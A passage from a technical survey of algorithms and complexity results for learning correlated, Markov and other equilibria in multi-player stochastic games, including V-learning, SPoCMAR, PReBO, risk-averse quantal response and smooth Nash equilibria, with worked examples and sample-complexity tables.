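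In this CE, as in Brown's EFCE, a player sees each recommendation only when play reaches the state it applies to, but the action she plays in place of the recommendation may also depend on all earlier states and joint actions. This matters because V-learning's plan, unlike Brown's, correlates recommendations across steps, so a player can learn something about the second round of Chicken from the first.

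### What a simulator adds

Each episode provides H samples of the game, so V-learning's bound for a CCE corresponds to H⁶ · S · N/ε² samples. With a simulator, the algorithm of Li and colleagues needs about H⁴ · S · MN/ε². In the ten-player example, these bounds are about 3.1 million and 1.25 million samples.

Besides a simulator, Li and colleagues use a better bonus. V-learning's bonus allows for the worst possible noise at every step, a variance of order H². But a player's total reward lies between 0 and H, so the variances across all steps add up to at most H². They therefore base the bonus on estimated variances, and prove a regret bound for FTRL that also depends on variances.

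However, their scheme samples each player's actions separately, so the number of samples it needs is proportional to M. V-learning's bound is smaller when the number of players exceeds H², or 25 in the example, even though its players have no simulator.

The lower bound with a simulator is H⁴ · S · N/ε² samples, or 125,000 in the example. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed as an open question whether any algorithm can match this bound when the number of players is large. They conjecture that one can, because V-learning already avoids the factor M.

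### No guarantee while learning

As Yorulmaz and colleagues point out, V-learning has no regret guarantee during learning, so the result does not bound what the players earn in the T episodes. The proof bounds the value of a plan that combines the strategies of one episode at step 1 with those of an earlier episode at step 2, and so on. But in episode k, the players use that episode's strategies at every step, and the proof does not bound the value of this combination. For the same reason, nothing guarantees that the average of all play is an equilibrium.

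Better analysis is unlikely to remove this limitation. Foster and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm that players run independently can give each of them low regret against history-dependent deviations. V-learning avoids this hardness result because its plan is a mixture of far more than T joint policies, and players need a seed to carry it out.

Players who have a seed can still switch to the plan once they have finished learning, which keeps regret at order T^(2/3), compared with T^(6/7) for PLL.

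### Faster convergence when the game is known

Players learning an unknown game from samples cannot avoid the factor 1/ε² in V-learning's bound. The factor comes from random noise, so it need not apply if each player learns the exact value of each of her actions at every state, given the others' current strategies. In one-shot games, players with this full feedback reach an equilibrium with an error of about 1/T after T rounds, instead of 1/√T. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2024) and *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria* (Mao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to stochastic games.

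Both groups keep V-learning's step sizes and its way of carrying out the plan, but they replace the bandit learner with an optimistic one inside Blum and Mansour's construction. They also use the log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. This keeps the player's final mixture of actions from jumping when the copies of the learner change their proposals slightly.

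If δ_hᵗ is the most any player can gain by deviating from step h on after t rounds, both proofs rest on the inequality

δ_hᵗ ≤ Σⱼ α_t^j · δ_{h+1}^j + the largest weighted swap regret at any state at step h.

We still need to bound the swap regret. The inequality requires a bound for each player, but the optimistic method, as in one-shot games, bounds the sum of all players' regrets. Swap regret is never negative, because the swap function that changes nothing has a gain of zero, so a bound on the sum also bounds each player's swap regret.

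External regret can be negative, so this argument fails for the CCE. Mao and colleagues instead divide the T rounds into stages, each longer than the last by a factor of 1 + 1/H, and update the values only between stages. Within a stage, the players at each state repeat a one-shot game with fixed rewards, so the known regret bounds for individual players apply. With H = 5 steps and a million rounds, there are only about 60 stages.

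| Target | Error after T rounds, without constants |
|---|---|
| CE, Cai and colleagues | M · H^3.5 · N³ · (log T)²/T |
| CE, Mao and colleagues | M · H^3.5 · N^2.5 · log T/T |
| CCE, Mao and colleagues | M · H³ · log N · (log T)⁵/T |

A CE is also a CCE, but the separate bound for the CCE is better when there are many actions, since it grows only with log N. In 2025 Yorulmaz and Başar reduced the (log T)⁵ factor in the CCE bound to log T. The earlier rates were T^(−3/4) for a CCE and T^(−1/2) for a CE, the latter from V-learning.

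The constants are large. For a CE, Mao and colleagues prove a bound with a constant of 6,144, which they made no effort to reduce. With two players, five steps, five actions and ε = 0.5, their theorem requires about nine billion rounds. In their simulation of a game with two players, two states and two actions, the error multiplied by T soon levelled off, in line with the theorem. It also levelled off for a CCE version that updates values in every round, though they have no proof for that version.

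Mao and colleagues' algorithm keeps a value for every joint action, so its tables grow like N^M. Cai and colleagues keep only one value per state and prove that this leads to exactly the same play. Their players don't need to know one another's strategies, only the expected rewards and transition probabilities that result from them. Players could estimate these quantities with a polynomial number of samples, but the sampling noise would bring back the factor of 1/ε².

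## Equilibria whose advice depends only on the state

V-learning's plan bases its advice at step 2 on the episode the seed picked at step 1, so players can get different advice in the same state depending on how they reached it. A Markov plan has one distribution over joint actions for each pair of state and step. Learning a Markov plan takes more episodes than V-learning needs. If the advice cannot depend on the step either, even computing a plan is PPAD-hard.

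### What a Markov plan is good for

A player can start following a Markov plan at any moment because she only needs to know the state and the step. To follow V-learning's plan, she also needs to know which earlier episode the players are copying.

A Markov plan is also easy to check when the game is known. If the others follow it, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and one pass of backward induction finds her best response. Suppose there are ten players with five actions each, and the plan stores 1,000 joint actions for each of 50 state-step pairs. Checking that no player can gain by deviating takes 10 · 50 · 5 · 1,000 = 2.5 million look-ups of a reward and a next-state distribution.

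The current state is not enough to choose a best response to a seeded mixture. In the matching game where player 2 chooses the same action at both steps, player 1 does best if she remembers her first reward. In general, every observation can give her information about which policy the seed selected, so the number of situations she must plan for grows with the length of the history.

Considering only Markov deviations does not seem to make checking an equilibrium easier either. If the seed picks one of K policies for the opponents, the player is looking for one Markov policy that does well on average in K decision processes. This is the problem behind Brown's MAX-3-SAT result. In the repaired version of his reduction, some Markov policy earns 1 against all K policies exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It seems to follow that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can check in general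 whether a seeded mixture is an equilibrium, even against Markov deviations. This is an inference from the reduction, which Brown uses only to show that learning is hard. The particular mixtures that V-learning produces may be easier to check.

### Learning with a policy cover

With a known game or a simulator, backward induction produces a Markov CCE. But players who can only play whole episodes must reach a state before they can learn what to do there, and some states are practically impossible to find. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of a state at step 2 that players reach only by choosing one particular joint action at step 1. Finding it can take about N^M episodes.

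But an equilibrium does not require the players to find that state. A player can get there alone only if the others already choose their parts of the joint action, and then she needs to try only her own N actions. The players therefore have to explore only the states that one of them could reach by deviating from the plan.

Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm, SPoCMAR ("Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax"), does this. Rmax is an older algorithm for a single learner, which treats every unexplored state as if it paid the maximum reward. SPoCMAR keeps a list of explored pairs of state and step and, for each of them, a stored joint plan that reaches it. The stored plans form the policy cover. Each stage goes as follows:

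1. The players learn at step H, then at step H − 1, and so on back to step 1. To learn at step h, they run each plan stored for that step for K episodes, and they also spend K episodes playing uniformly at random. In each episode, they follow the plan up to step h − 1 and use fresh bandit learners at step h.
2. At an explored pair, a learner's reward is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. At an unexplored pair, it is H − h + 1, the maximum, whatever the players do.
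3. The new plan for each pair draws one of the recorded joint actions at random. The value estimate is the average recorded reward, or the maximum if the pair is unexplored.
4. The players run the complete new plan to see where it leads. If it reaches an unexplored pair with an estimated probability of at least p = ε/(16SH²), they add the pair to the list, store the plan as the way to reach it, and begin a new stage. Otherwise they stop.

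Every stage of SPoCMAR except the last adds a pair of a state and a step, so with ten states and ten steps there are at most 100 stages before the last. With the same numbers of states and steps, Brown's bound on the number of epochs in PLL was 2.6 × 10^10. When PLL's players relearn the early steps, they may stop reaching a later state, whereas SPoCMAR's players keep the plan that took them there.

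The final plan is an approximate equilibrium for much the same reason as PLL's. The proof uses an imaginary game that matches the real one at explored pairs but, once play reaches an unexplored pair, gives the maximum reward from then on. The learners' low regret makes the final plan an approximate CCE of this imaginary game. A player who deviates earns at least as much in the imaginary game as in the real one, and a player who obeys earns almost the same in both, since the plan hardly ever reaches an unexplored pair. So no player can gain much by deviating in the real game either. With Daskalakis and colleagues' parameters, learning and estimation errors add at most 5ε/8 to a player's possible gain, and unexplored pairs add at most 3ε/16.

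### What the cover costs

The number of episodes follows from the steps above. There are up to S · H stages, each with H steps and up to S stored plans per step, which makes H²S²K episodes. A stored plan may reach its pair with a probability of only about p/2, and the learners need on the order of H⁶N/ε² visits. K is therefore of order H⁶N/(ε²p), or H⁸SN/ε³, and the total is H^10 · S³ · N/ε³, up to logarithms. (Later papers sometimes quote this bound with H^11.)

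The third factor of 1/ε comes from the threshold p. SPoCMAR treats a pair as either unexplored or fully explored, and a pair reached with probability p needs as many visits as any other. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) removes this factor with a method called policy replay. Its algorithm for games with few states is PReBO ("Policy Replay with Bandit Oracle").

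PReBO also relearns all steps backwards, but its cover consists of whole past plans, each with a weight. For every training episode, the players draw a plan from the cover with probability proportional to its weight. The value estimates include a bonus that shrinks with more visits, as in V-learning, so a rarely visited pair gets a rough estimate instead of counting as unexplored. After relearning, the players run the new plan until the number of visits to some pair has roughly doubled. They then add the plan to the cover, weighted by the number of episodes they ran it, and relearn. Each count can double only logarithmically many times, so about S · H rounds of relearning are enough.

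The table uses the example from the section on V-learning, with ten players, five actions, five steps, ten states and ε = 0.5. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Advice depends on | Bound on episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | The history | H⁵ · S · N/ε² | 6 × 10^5 |
| Centralised, estimates every joint action | State and step | H⁴ · S² · N^M/ε² | 2 × 10^12 |
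| SPoCMAR | State and step | H^10 · S³ · N/ε³ | 4 × 10^11 |
| PReBO | State and step | H⁶ · S² · N/ε² | 3 × 10^7 |

SPoCMAR was the first algorithm to learn a Markov CCE without a simulator in a number of episodes polynomial in all parameters. But in the example, its bound is lower than the centralised one only with nine or more players, while PReBO's is lower with four or more. PReBO's players need H · S times as many episodes to learn a Markov plan as V-learning needs for its plan, or 50 times as many in the example. If they use learners with low swap regret, they reach a Markov CE, which multiplies the number of episodes by a further factor of N. Cui and colleagues describe this as the first efficient algorithm for learning a Markov CE.

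PReBO, like SPoCMAR, requires a common seed during learning, because the players keep replaying correlated plans.

### When there are too many states to list

None of these bounds is useful if the states are, say, all positions in a board game. The usual remedy with a single learner is to describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and to assume that the value of an action is a weighted sum of these features. The learner then estimates d weights instead of a value for every state.

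Giving features to every state and joint action requires S · N^M features in a general game with S states. Cui and colleagues instead give each player features of only the state and her own action. They assume that her values are approximately linear in these features whenever the other players follow fixed, uncorrelated policies. A general game then needs only S · N features per player. Congestion games, in which players choose sets of roads and each road gives less reward as more players use it, need even fewer. With 20 roads, a player may have up to about a million sets to choose from, but 20 features are enough because her reward is the sum of the rewards from her roads.

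Separate bandit learners no longer work here, because the same weights determine the values at many states. But since the players all run the same algorithm, they can hold their strategies fixed while they sample many episodes and estimate each player's weights by regression. Each player then has an estimate for each of her actions, so she can run a full-information method such as Hedge.

This algorithm, PReFI, takes about M⁴ · H^10 · d⁴/ε⁴ samples. This bound doesn't depend separately on the number of states and grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. The players also exchange about one bit per round to agree on when to extend the cover. If the features only approximate the true values, the permitted gain grows in proportion to the approximation error. For the small game in the table, d is 50 and the bound is about 10^19, so the method makes sense only when there are far fewer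 good features than states.

Cui and colleagues compare their result with concurrent work by Wang and colleagues (2023), whose bound for similar games grows more slowly with d, H and 1/ε but polynomially with N. The bounds rest on different assumptions, so neither is simply better.

### Advice that ignores the step

A discounted game has no last step, so it is natural to look for a stationary equilibrium, which gives the same advice whenever play returns to a state. Such equilibria always exist, as Fink proved for Nash equilibria. Unlike in a finite-horizon game, computing one is circular, because the advice at the current state depends on the values of the states that follow, and those values depend on the advice at the current state.

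A small game shows the effect. It is turn-based, which means that a single player's action determines the rewards and the next state.

- In state A, player 1 chooses. If she Keeps, she earns 1, player 2 earns nothing, and play stays in A. If she Sends, she earns nothing, player 2 earns 3, and play moves to B.
- In state B, player 2 chooses. If she Keeps, she earns 1, player 1 earns 3, and play stays in B. If she Sends, both earn nothing and play returns to A.

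The discount factor is 3/4. If player 2 always Keeps, player 1 wants to Send, because B pays her 3 per step. If player 1 always Sends, player 2 wants to Send too, to collect 3 on each return to A. But then player 1 prefers to Keep, after which player 2 also prefers to Keep, and the cycle starts again. The only stationary equilibrium is mixed. Player 1 Sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. B is then worth 16/3 to player 1, so Sending earns her 3/4 · 16/3 = 4, the same as Keeping forever.

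With a finite horizon, backward induction solves the same game without any mixing:

| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in A | Keep | Send | Send | Keep | Keep | Keep | Send |
| Player 2 in B | Keep | Keep | Send | Send | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Each column follows from the one before it. The advice keeps changing, but a plan that depends on the step is allowed to change.

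### Why taking turns turns a CCE into a Nash equilibrium

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard for some constant ε > 0, even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. This is surprising because correlation makes equilibria of one-shot games easy to compute. But correlation doesn't help in turn-based games, and Golowich (2023) gives the short argument in *Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. Suppose the players randomise independently, each with the same probabilities as in a stationary CCE. Only one player's action matters at each state, and its probabilities have not changed, so play has the same distribution as before. Any deviation also has the same effect as before. The independent policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, so an algorithm for stationary CCEs would also find stationary Nash equilibria.

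To show that stationary Nash equilibria are hard to find, the proof encodes a generalised circuit in the game, as for one-shot games, except that each wire is now a state instead of a player. Golowich shows how to force the value z at a state v to equal x + y, the sum of the values at states u₁ and u₂, with the help of an extra state w:

- In w, action 1 leads to v, and action 0 leads to u₁ or u₂ with equal probability. The player in charge of w earns 1 if the next action is 1 at u₁ or u₂, and 1/2 if it is 1 at v. So she compares z/2 with (x + y)/2.
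- In v, action 1 leads to a dead end worth 0, and action 0 leads to w. There, the player in charge of v earns 1/2 if the action is 1 and loses 1/2 if it is 0.

The players at w and v have the same incentives as the helper W and player Z in the one-shot version, so z must again equal x + y, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. This works only if the players care about little beyond the next step, so the construction starts with a tiny discount factor. One can then raise it to 1/2 without changing any values by sending play to the dead end more often.

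This version has a separate player for every state. With only two players, the rewards that one gate requires can interfere with those of another, and Daskalakis and colleagues had to rewrite the circuit to prevent this. Their reduction needs extremely accurate equilibria. Even if each gate could be wrong by 1/6, a player could be allowed to gain only about 10^(−49) by deviating.

*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) gives a much simpler reduction from Pure-Circuit. It uses circuits whose wires fall into two groups, which can be assigned to the two players without conflict. This proves hardness for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when total payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The paper also proves that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD, so such a game always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities,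 like the 2/3 and 5/12 above. With three players, the probabilities may have to be irrational. Deng and colleagues had already shown that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD for general stochastic games, so the approximate problem is PPAD-complete.

These constants apply to perfect equilibria, which must hold from every state. For plans that need to be equilibria only from the initial distribution, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness for an error of order 1/S. They also prove hardness for a constant error assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI proved in autumn 2026.

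### Hardness without the collapse

Farina and colleagues showed in July 2026 that stationary CCEs are hard to compute even in games where correlation matters, unlike in turn-based games. In their games, both players' actions affect the rewards at the same state, and a single player, the controller, determines all transitions. Each player has two actions, and the discount factor can be any constant from 1/16 up to 1.

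Correlated plans make the proof difficult because they can leave a wire's value undetermined. Suppose the second player earns 1 whenever her action matches the controller's. If the players choose their actions by a coin flip that they can both see, she earns 1 every time, while any fixed action would earn her only 1/2 on average. So the matching reward alone does not force either player towards a definite 0 or 1.

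Farina and colleagues therefore use two conditions. The controller's two actions lead to states with different values, and if the difference is large enough, she has to choose the better action almost always. The second player could then earn nearly 1 by always choosing that action, so in equilibrium she must match the controller almost always, and her probabilities copy the controller's choice. The controller's reward at a state depends mainly on the second player's action there, so the copied bit affects how much the controller gains by going to that state from another one. In a NOT gate, for example, action 0 at the output can lead to the input state and action 1 to a dead end of middling value. If the input is 1, the input state is the better destination, so the output is 0.

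Farina and colleagues work out an instance of these games whose CCEs do not become Nash equilibria when the players randomise separately. No hard single-controller game can have the property that its CCEs collapse to Nash equilibria in this way, because a known policy-gradient method efficiently finds stationary Nash equilibria in the single-controller games that have it. The hardness also depends on both the controller and the other players affecting the rewards. If the controller affected only the transitions and the others only the rewards, one could solve a one-shot game at each state and then a single decision problem for the controller.

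Equilibria in these games become easy to compute again under a slightly weaker requirement. Because no-regret learning works with a single controller, the players can learn a mixture of stationary policies and use a random seed to pick one. Each policy in the mixture is stationary, but the mixture is not Markov because the seed links the advice across states and visits. Computation is hard only when the advice must follow a single rule based on the state alone.

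### What a step counter buys

The reductions rely on plans that give the same advice on every visit to a state. For example, the looped gate z = 1 − z forces z = 1/2 in a stationary plan. If z may change with the step, it can alternate between 0 and 1, and the plan no longer solves the circuit. Backward induction works because step-dependent plans avoid this fixed-point problem.

A discounted game therefore becomes tractable if players' actions can depend on the step number as well as the state. Players can follow a plan for the first log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps and act arbitrarily afterwards. For a discount factor γ of 1/2 and ε = 0.0006, this is 15 steps, so the plan has 15 entries per state. It replaces a stationary plan, which may be infeasible to compute. SPoCMAR learns a step-dependent plan in about S³ · N/((1 − γ)^10 · ε³) episodes.

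The truncated plan is an equilibrium when seen from the start, but players who reach step 16 have only arbitrary advice left and would want a new plan. A stationary equilibrium that holds at every state remains an equilibrium however long play has lasted. The difference matters little if play restarts regularly, and more if play is a single long run.

### Learners who never settle on one plan

Ordinary reinforcement-learning programs do not count steps in this way. Each adjusts a stationary policy as it learns, and when several learn at once, their policies may never converge. In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) propose the Markov Bayes CCE to describe such play.

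The definition starts with a lottery over profiles Π, where a profile consists of one independent stationary policy per player. The mediator draws a profile and then a state s, with the probability that play under Π visits s. The players see the state but not the profile. Before hearing her recommendation, a player may choose some fixed action b for this one visit. Afterwards everybody follows Π. Let Qᵢ(s, a; Π) be player i's reward for the joint action a in s plus the discounted value of following Π from the next state on. The lottery is a Markov Bayes CCE if

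E[ Qᵢ(s, (b, a₋ᵢ); Π) − Qᵢ(s, a; Π) | s ] ≤ 0

for every player i, every action b and every state s that occurs with positive probability. With one state, this is an ordinary CCE. If the lottery has only one possible profile and every state occurs, it is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

In a one-shot game, a lottery over independent strategies is equivalent to a joint distribution. In a stochastic game it is not, because averaging the profiles state by state changes the players' expected future payoffs. D'Andrea and Light illustrate this with two players who can invest in a public good. The good state pays each player 1 per step and the bad state pays nothing. Investing costs 1/2. Play moves from the bad state to the good one with probability 1/3 if one player invests and 2/3 if both do. It stays in the good state with probability 3/4, whatever they do. The discount factor is 4/5.

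Nobody invests in the good state. In the bad state, a player wants to invest only if the other does so with probability below 1/2. So in a stationary equilibrium, either one player always invests in that state and the other never does, or both invest with probability 1/2. Stationary CCEs allow no other investment probabilities.

Now suppose the lottery chooses with equal probability between two profiles, in each of which one player invests with probability 2/3 and the other never invests. For player 1 in the bad state, investing for certain on this visit would gain her 0.038 in the profile where she is the investor and lose her 0.038 in the other. She doesn't know which profile applies, so she would gain nothing on average, and never investing is worse than obeying. The lottery is therefore a Markov Bayes CCE in which each player invests a third of the time. A stationary plan with those averages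 is not an equilibrium, because each player would want to invest.

### Two algorithms, and what the concept gives up

D'Andrea and Light link the concept to a form of regret. At each visit to a state, they measure what a player would have gained by taking a different action if everyone had then followed their current policies forever. For each state, the regret is the total gain of the best fixed action over all visits. If its average goes to zero, the play of the algorithms below approaches the set of Markov Bayes CCEs. This happens if each player has low regret at every state and accurate estimates of the value of the current policies.

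Two standard designs do this. In an actor-critic algorithm, each player keeps value estimates (the critic) and adjusts her action probabilities (the actor) with a no-regret method such as Hedge. The players learn from one unbroken run and see one another's actions. The average regret falls like T^(−r), where T is the number of steps and r is any positive number below 1/(2M(d + 1) + 4). Here d is the largest number of transitions needed to reach one state from another under random play. For two players and d = 1, the limit on r is 1/12, so halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as many steps. For ten players with the same d, the limit is 1/44 and the factor exceeds 10^13. The critic has an entry for every joint action, so its tables grow like N^M.

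The other algorithm is a policy-gradient method. Players keep their policies fixed for an episode of random length and see only their own actions and payoffs. They then shift their probabilities towards actions that were followed by high returns. The expected average regret falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes.

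These guarantees are possible because the equilibrium only has to rule out gains from changing an action on one visit, not from committing to a different policy. The restriction matters when the profile is drawn by lottery, but not when there is a single profile, since a player who can then gain by a lasting change can also gain by changing one action somewhere. In the investment game, suppose player 1 decides before play begins that she will always invest in the bad state. She then spends more time in that state under the profile where investing benefits her than under the one where it doesn't, because in the latter the other player helps her to leave. Her discounted number of visits is about 3.0 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, and she gains 0.012 on average if play starts in the bad state. A Markov Bayes CCE therefore need not rule out the deviations that an NFCCE does. A player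 who watched the other's actions could work out which profile applies and gain more.

The gap is small in some games with many players. Suppose each player's influence on the next state is at most a constant divided by M, as in routing traffic through a large network. D'Andrea and Light show that, for a fixed discount factor, averaging the joint actions chosen at each state under either algorithm gives a policy close to a stationary Markov CCE, with an error of order 1/M. The result for the policy-gradient method also requires every state to be a possible starting state. This does not contradict the hardness results, which concern two-player games where a single action can determine the next state.

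## Other replacements for Nash equilibrium, and games that do not need one

Players can learn correlated equilibria, but they usually need a common random seed to play one. Other concepts keep the players independent and relax the requirement that each responds optimally. This helps most when there are few players. In some classes of games, though, the structure of the rewards lets even a large group learn a Nash equilibrium.

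### Players who make mistakes

In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In the logit version, a player chooses action b with probability proportional to exp(u(b)/θ), where u(b) is her expected reward from b against the others' strategies and θ > 0 is the noise level. When θ is large, she chooses almost uniformly at random, and as θ falls to zero, she approaches a best response.

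In state X of Go-or-Wait, if the other player Dares with probability p, Dare earns 1 − 3p more than Careful. For θ = 1, the equilibrium condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(3p − 1)), which gives p ≈ 0.43, compared with 1/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. For any θ above 3/4, a change in one player's probability causes a smaller change in the other's response, so there is only one equilibrium and players who keep responding to each other converge to it. At θ = 0.1 there are three equilibria, one with p ≈ 0.35 and two very close to (Dare, Careful) and (Careful, Dare).

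The convergence argument works in any one-shot game with rewards between 0 and 1 if θ exceeds (M − 1)/2. With ten players, θ must exceed 4.5, and at that level a player choosing between actions with rewards 0 and 1 picks the better one only 56 per cent of the time. A logit player loses at most θ log N relative to her best response, so when there is little noise (small θ), a quantal response equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find.

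### Adding caution

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combine noise with risk aversion. Each player imagines an adversary who shifts the other players' probabilities to hurt her but pays a price for doing so. Player i chooses the mixed strategy xᵢ that maximises

min over p of { E[ rᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) ] + (1/τᵢ) · D(p, x₋ᵢ) } − θᵢ · ν(xᵢ),

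where b comes from xᵢ and a₋ᵢ from the adversary's distribution p. D measures how far p is from the others' true strategies x₋ᵢ, and ν penalises strategies that concentrate on few actions. A larger τᵢ makes shifting cheaper for the adversary and the player more cautious. If all players choose in this way, their strategies form a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE).

When D is the relative entropy, a risk-averse player values an uncertain reward r at −(1/τ) · log E[exp(−τr)]. In the mixed Nash equilibrium of Chicken, Dare and Careful both earn 14/3 on average. With τ = 1, however, the player values Dare at 1.10 and Careful at 3.06, because Dare sometimes earns nothing. The players are averse only to randomness they don't control. If they also disliked their own randomisation, an equilibrium might not exist.

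To compute an RQE, Mazumdar and colleagues add the M imagined adversaries to the game as players. When all payoffs are summed, each player's reward cancels against her adversary's, leaving only terms that each depend on a single player's strategy. If the noise is large enough, these terms have the right curvature for equilibrium collapse, so the average strategies in any CCE of the enlarged game form a Nash equilibrium of it. The original players' part of that equilibrium is an RQE. No-regret learning therefore finds an RQE by finding a CCE of the enlarged game.

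For two players, "large enough" means

θ₁τ₁ · θ₂τ₂ ≥ 1.

This holds for two combinations of penalties. One is the relative entropy with the log barrier, ν(x) = −Σ log x(b), and the other is the reversed relative entropy with the entropy penalty that produces logit choice. For M players, the corresponding condition is

θᵢ ≥ Σ 1/τⱼ for every player i, where the sum runs over the other players j.

The condition does not involve the rewards, so it covers all games at once. With several opponents, D must contain a separate relative entropy for each, because a single relative entropy for their joint distribution lacks the convexity that the proof requires.

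In Chicken, the following equilibria use relative entropy and the log barrier, and each just meets the two-player condition:

| Noise θ | Risk aversion τ | Probability of Dare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

The first pair of players almost assumes the worst, and the last pair chooses almost as if by coin toss. In the middle row, each player Dares 30 per cent of the time, but the other acts as if the figure were 98 per cent. The condition excludes players with both little noise and little caution, who would play close to a Nash equilibrium.

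### Is the condition plausible?

Mazumdar and colleagues compared their equilibria with human play in 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments. For each game, they found parameters in the computable range that reproduce people's average choices to within one per cent. This is a weak test because each player has only two actions, so the model has four adjustable parameters to match two frequencies per game. It shows that the computability condition does not rule out human behaviour in small games, but not that people have these parameters.

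The condition becomes much more demanding as the number of players grows. For ten identical players it requires θτ ≥ 9. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and θ = 1. A player with the log barrier then picks the better of two actions only 62 per cent of the time, even when one gives 1 and the other gives 0. She also needs τ = 9, which means she would accept a certain 0.08 in place of a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. If instead τ = 1, she values the coin toss at a more ordinary 0.38, but θ has to be 9, and she picks the better action only 51 per cent of the time. A designer can give software such preferences, but they are hard to believe as a description of people in large groups.

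In a game with H steps, backward induction finds an RQE, even when players are also risk-averse about the next state. When the game is unknown, Mazumdar and colleagues' learning guarantee assumes a simulator and samples every state, step and joint action equally often, so the number of samples grows like N^M. Computing the equilibrium also involves joint actions, because each player's adversary in a general game chooses among the other players' N^(M−1) joint actions. "Tractable" here means polynomial in the size of the reward table.

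Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, remove the simulator and allow a very large state space. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d features of the state and the joint action. In each episode, their algorithm estimates optimistic values by regression, solves for an approximate RQE at the states it reaches, and plays it. Over T episodes, the sum of the largest gains from deviating is of order

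H(1 + θ log N) · √(T · d³ · H³),

plus a term for errors in estimating risk and solving the one-shot games. The last term grows in proportion to T, so those errors have to be small. The features describe joint actions, so for ten players, five actions and ten states a general game would need about 98 million of them.

Gonzales and colleagues stress the stability of RQE. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. A rule that selects the better pure Nash equilibrium switches actions as α passes 1, so a tiny estimation error can change the whole policy. An RQE with enough regularisation is unique and changes at most in proportion to the error. In tests on coordination games, the learned RQE policies did about as well as Nash-based ones with their training partners and were substantially more robust with unfamiliar partners.

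### Deviations that have to spread out

Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Nash Equilibria*, restrict the deviations instead. A mixed strategy over N actions is σ-smooth if it gives no action a probability above 1/(σN). With 100 actions and σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.1, so a player's best smooth deviation plays each of her ten best actions with probability 0.1. Independent strategies form a σ-smooth Nash equilibrium if no player gains by switching to a σ-smooth strategy. In the strong version, the equilibrium strategies must also be σ-smooth.

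For σ = 1/N, every strategy is smooth, so the concept is ordinary Nash equilibrium. For σ = 1, the only possible deviation is to choose uniformly at random, so uniform play is an equilibrium of every game. Intermediate values suit players who cannot aim at a single action. Daskalakis and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on σ, the best smooth response earns at least as much as a logit response.

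Smooth equilibria are faster to compute because smaller samples are enough. The sampling method for ordinary two-player equilibria needs about (log N)/ε² draws from each strategy, because the sample must be accurate for all N possible deviations. A smooth deviation averages over at least σN actions, so errors on a few of them have little effect, and about M · log(M/σ)/ε² draws are enough, however large N is. Trying all collections of this many actions takes polynomial time for fixed M, σ and ε.

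A randomised algorithm is faster still, with a running time that does not depend on N. If it draws enough actions uniformly at random, the sample very probably contains the draws that a smooth equilibrium strategy would have produced. The algorithm can then search within the sample and estimate the best smooth deviation by averaging the top fraction σ of another random sample. It finds only the weak version of the equilibrium, but a slower, deterministic method finds the strong one in polynomial time for fixed M, σ and ε. These results are theoretical. With two players, σ = ε = 0.1 and hidden constants set to 1, the running time of the simple search is about N^1,200.

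| Setting | Finding a σ-smooth Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| M, σ and ε fixed, any N | Time independent of N (weak version) |
| Two players, σ = 1/6, ε shrinking like one over a polynomial in N | PPAD-hard |
| Two players, some fixed ε, σ shrinking like a power of 1/N | Quasipolynomial time, if ETH for PPAD holds |
| M growing, some fixed σ and ε | At least 2^Ω(M) queries |

The hard games in the second row have large extra payoffs that force each player to spread her probability evenly over K pairs of actions. She can shift 1/K of her probability to any one action. This deviation is smooth, and it earns her 1/K of the gain from shifting all of it there. An accurate smooth equilibrium is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium of these games.

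The last row matters most for games with many players, because smoothness removes the difficulty of having many actions but not that of having many players. When each player has two actions, σ = 1/2 allows every strategy, so the exponential lower bound for ordinary approximate equilibria applies unchanged, as it does to weak approximate equilibria.

Backward induction extends the method to several steps if deviations have to be smooth at every state. The gain from deviating in each one-shot game must then be below ε/H, while rewards can be as large as H, so the exponent in the running time grows like H⁴.

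### Ruling out foolish recommendations

Correlated equilibria may also be too permissive. A CCE can consist entirely of dominated actions, as in the matching game with primed actions. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, therefore look for correlated equilibria made only of rationalizable actions, which are those left after repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions. With a tolerance Δ, one removes an action only if some strategy beats it by at least Δ against every remaining combination of the other players' actions.

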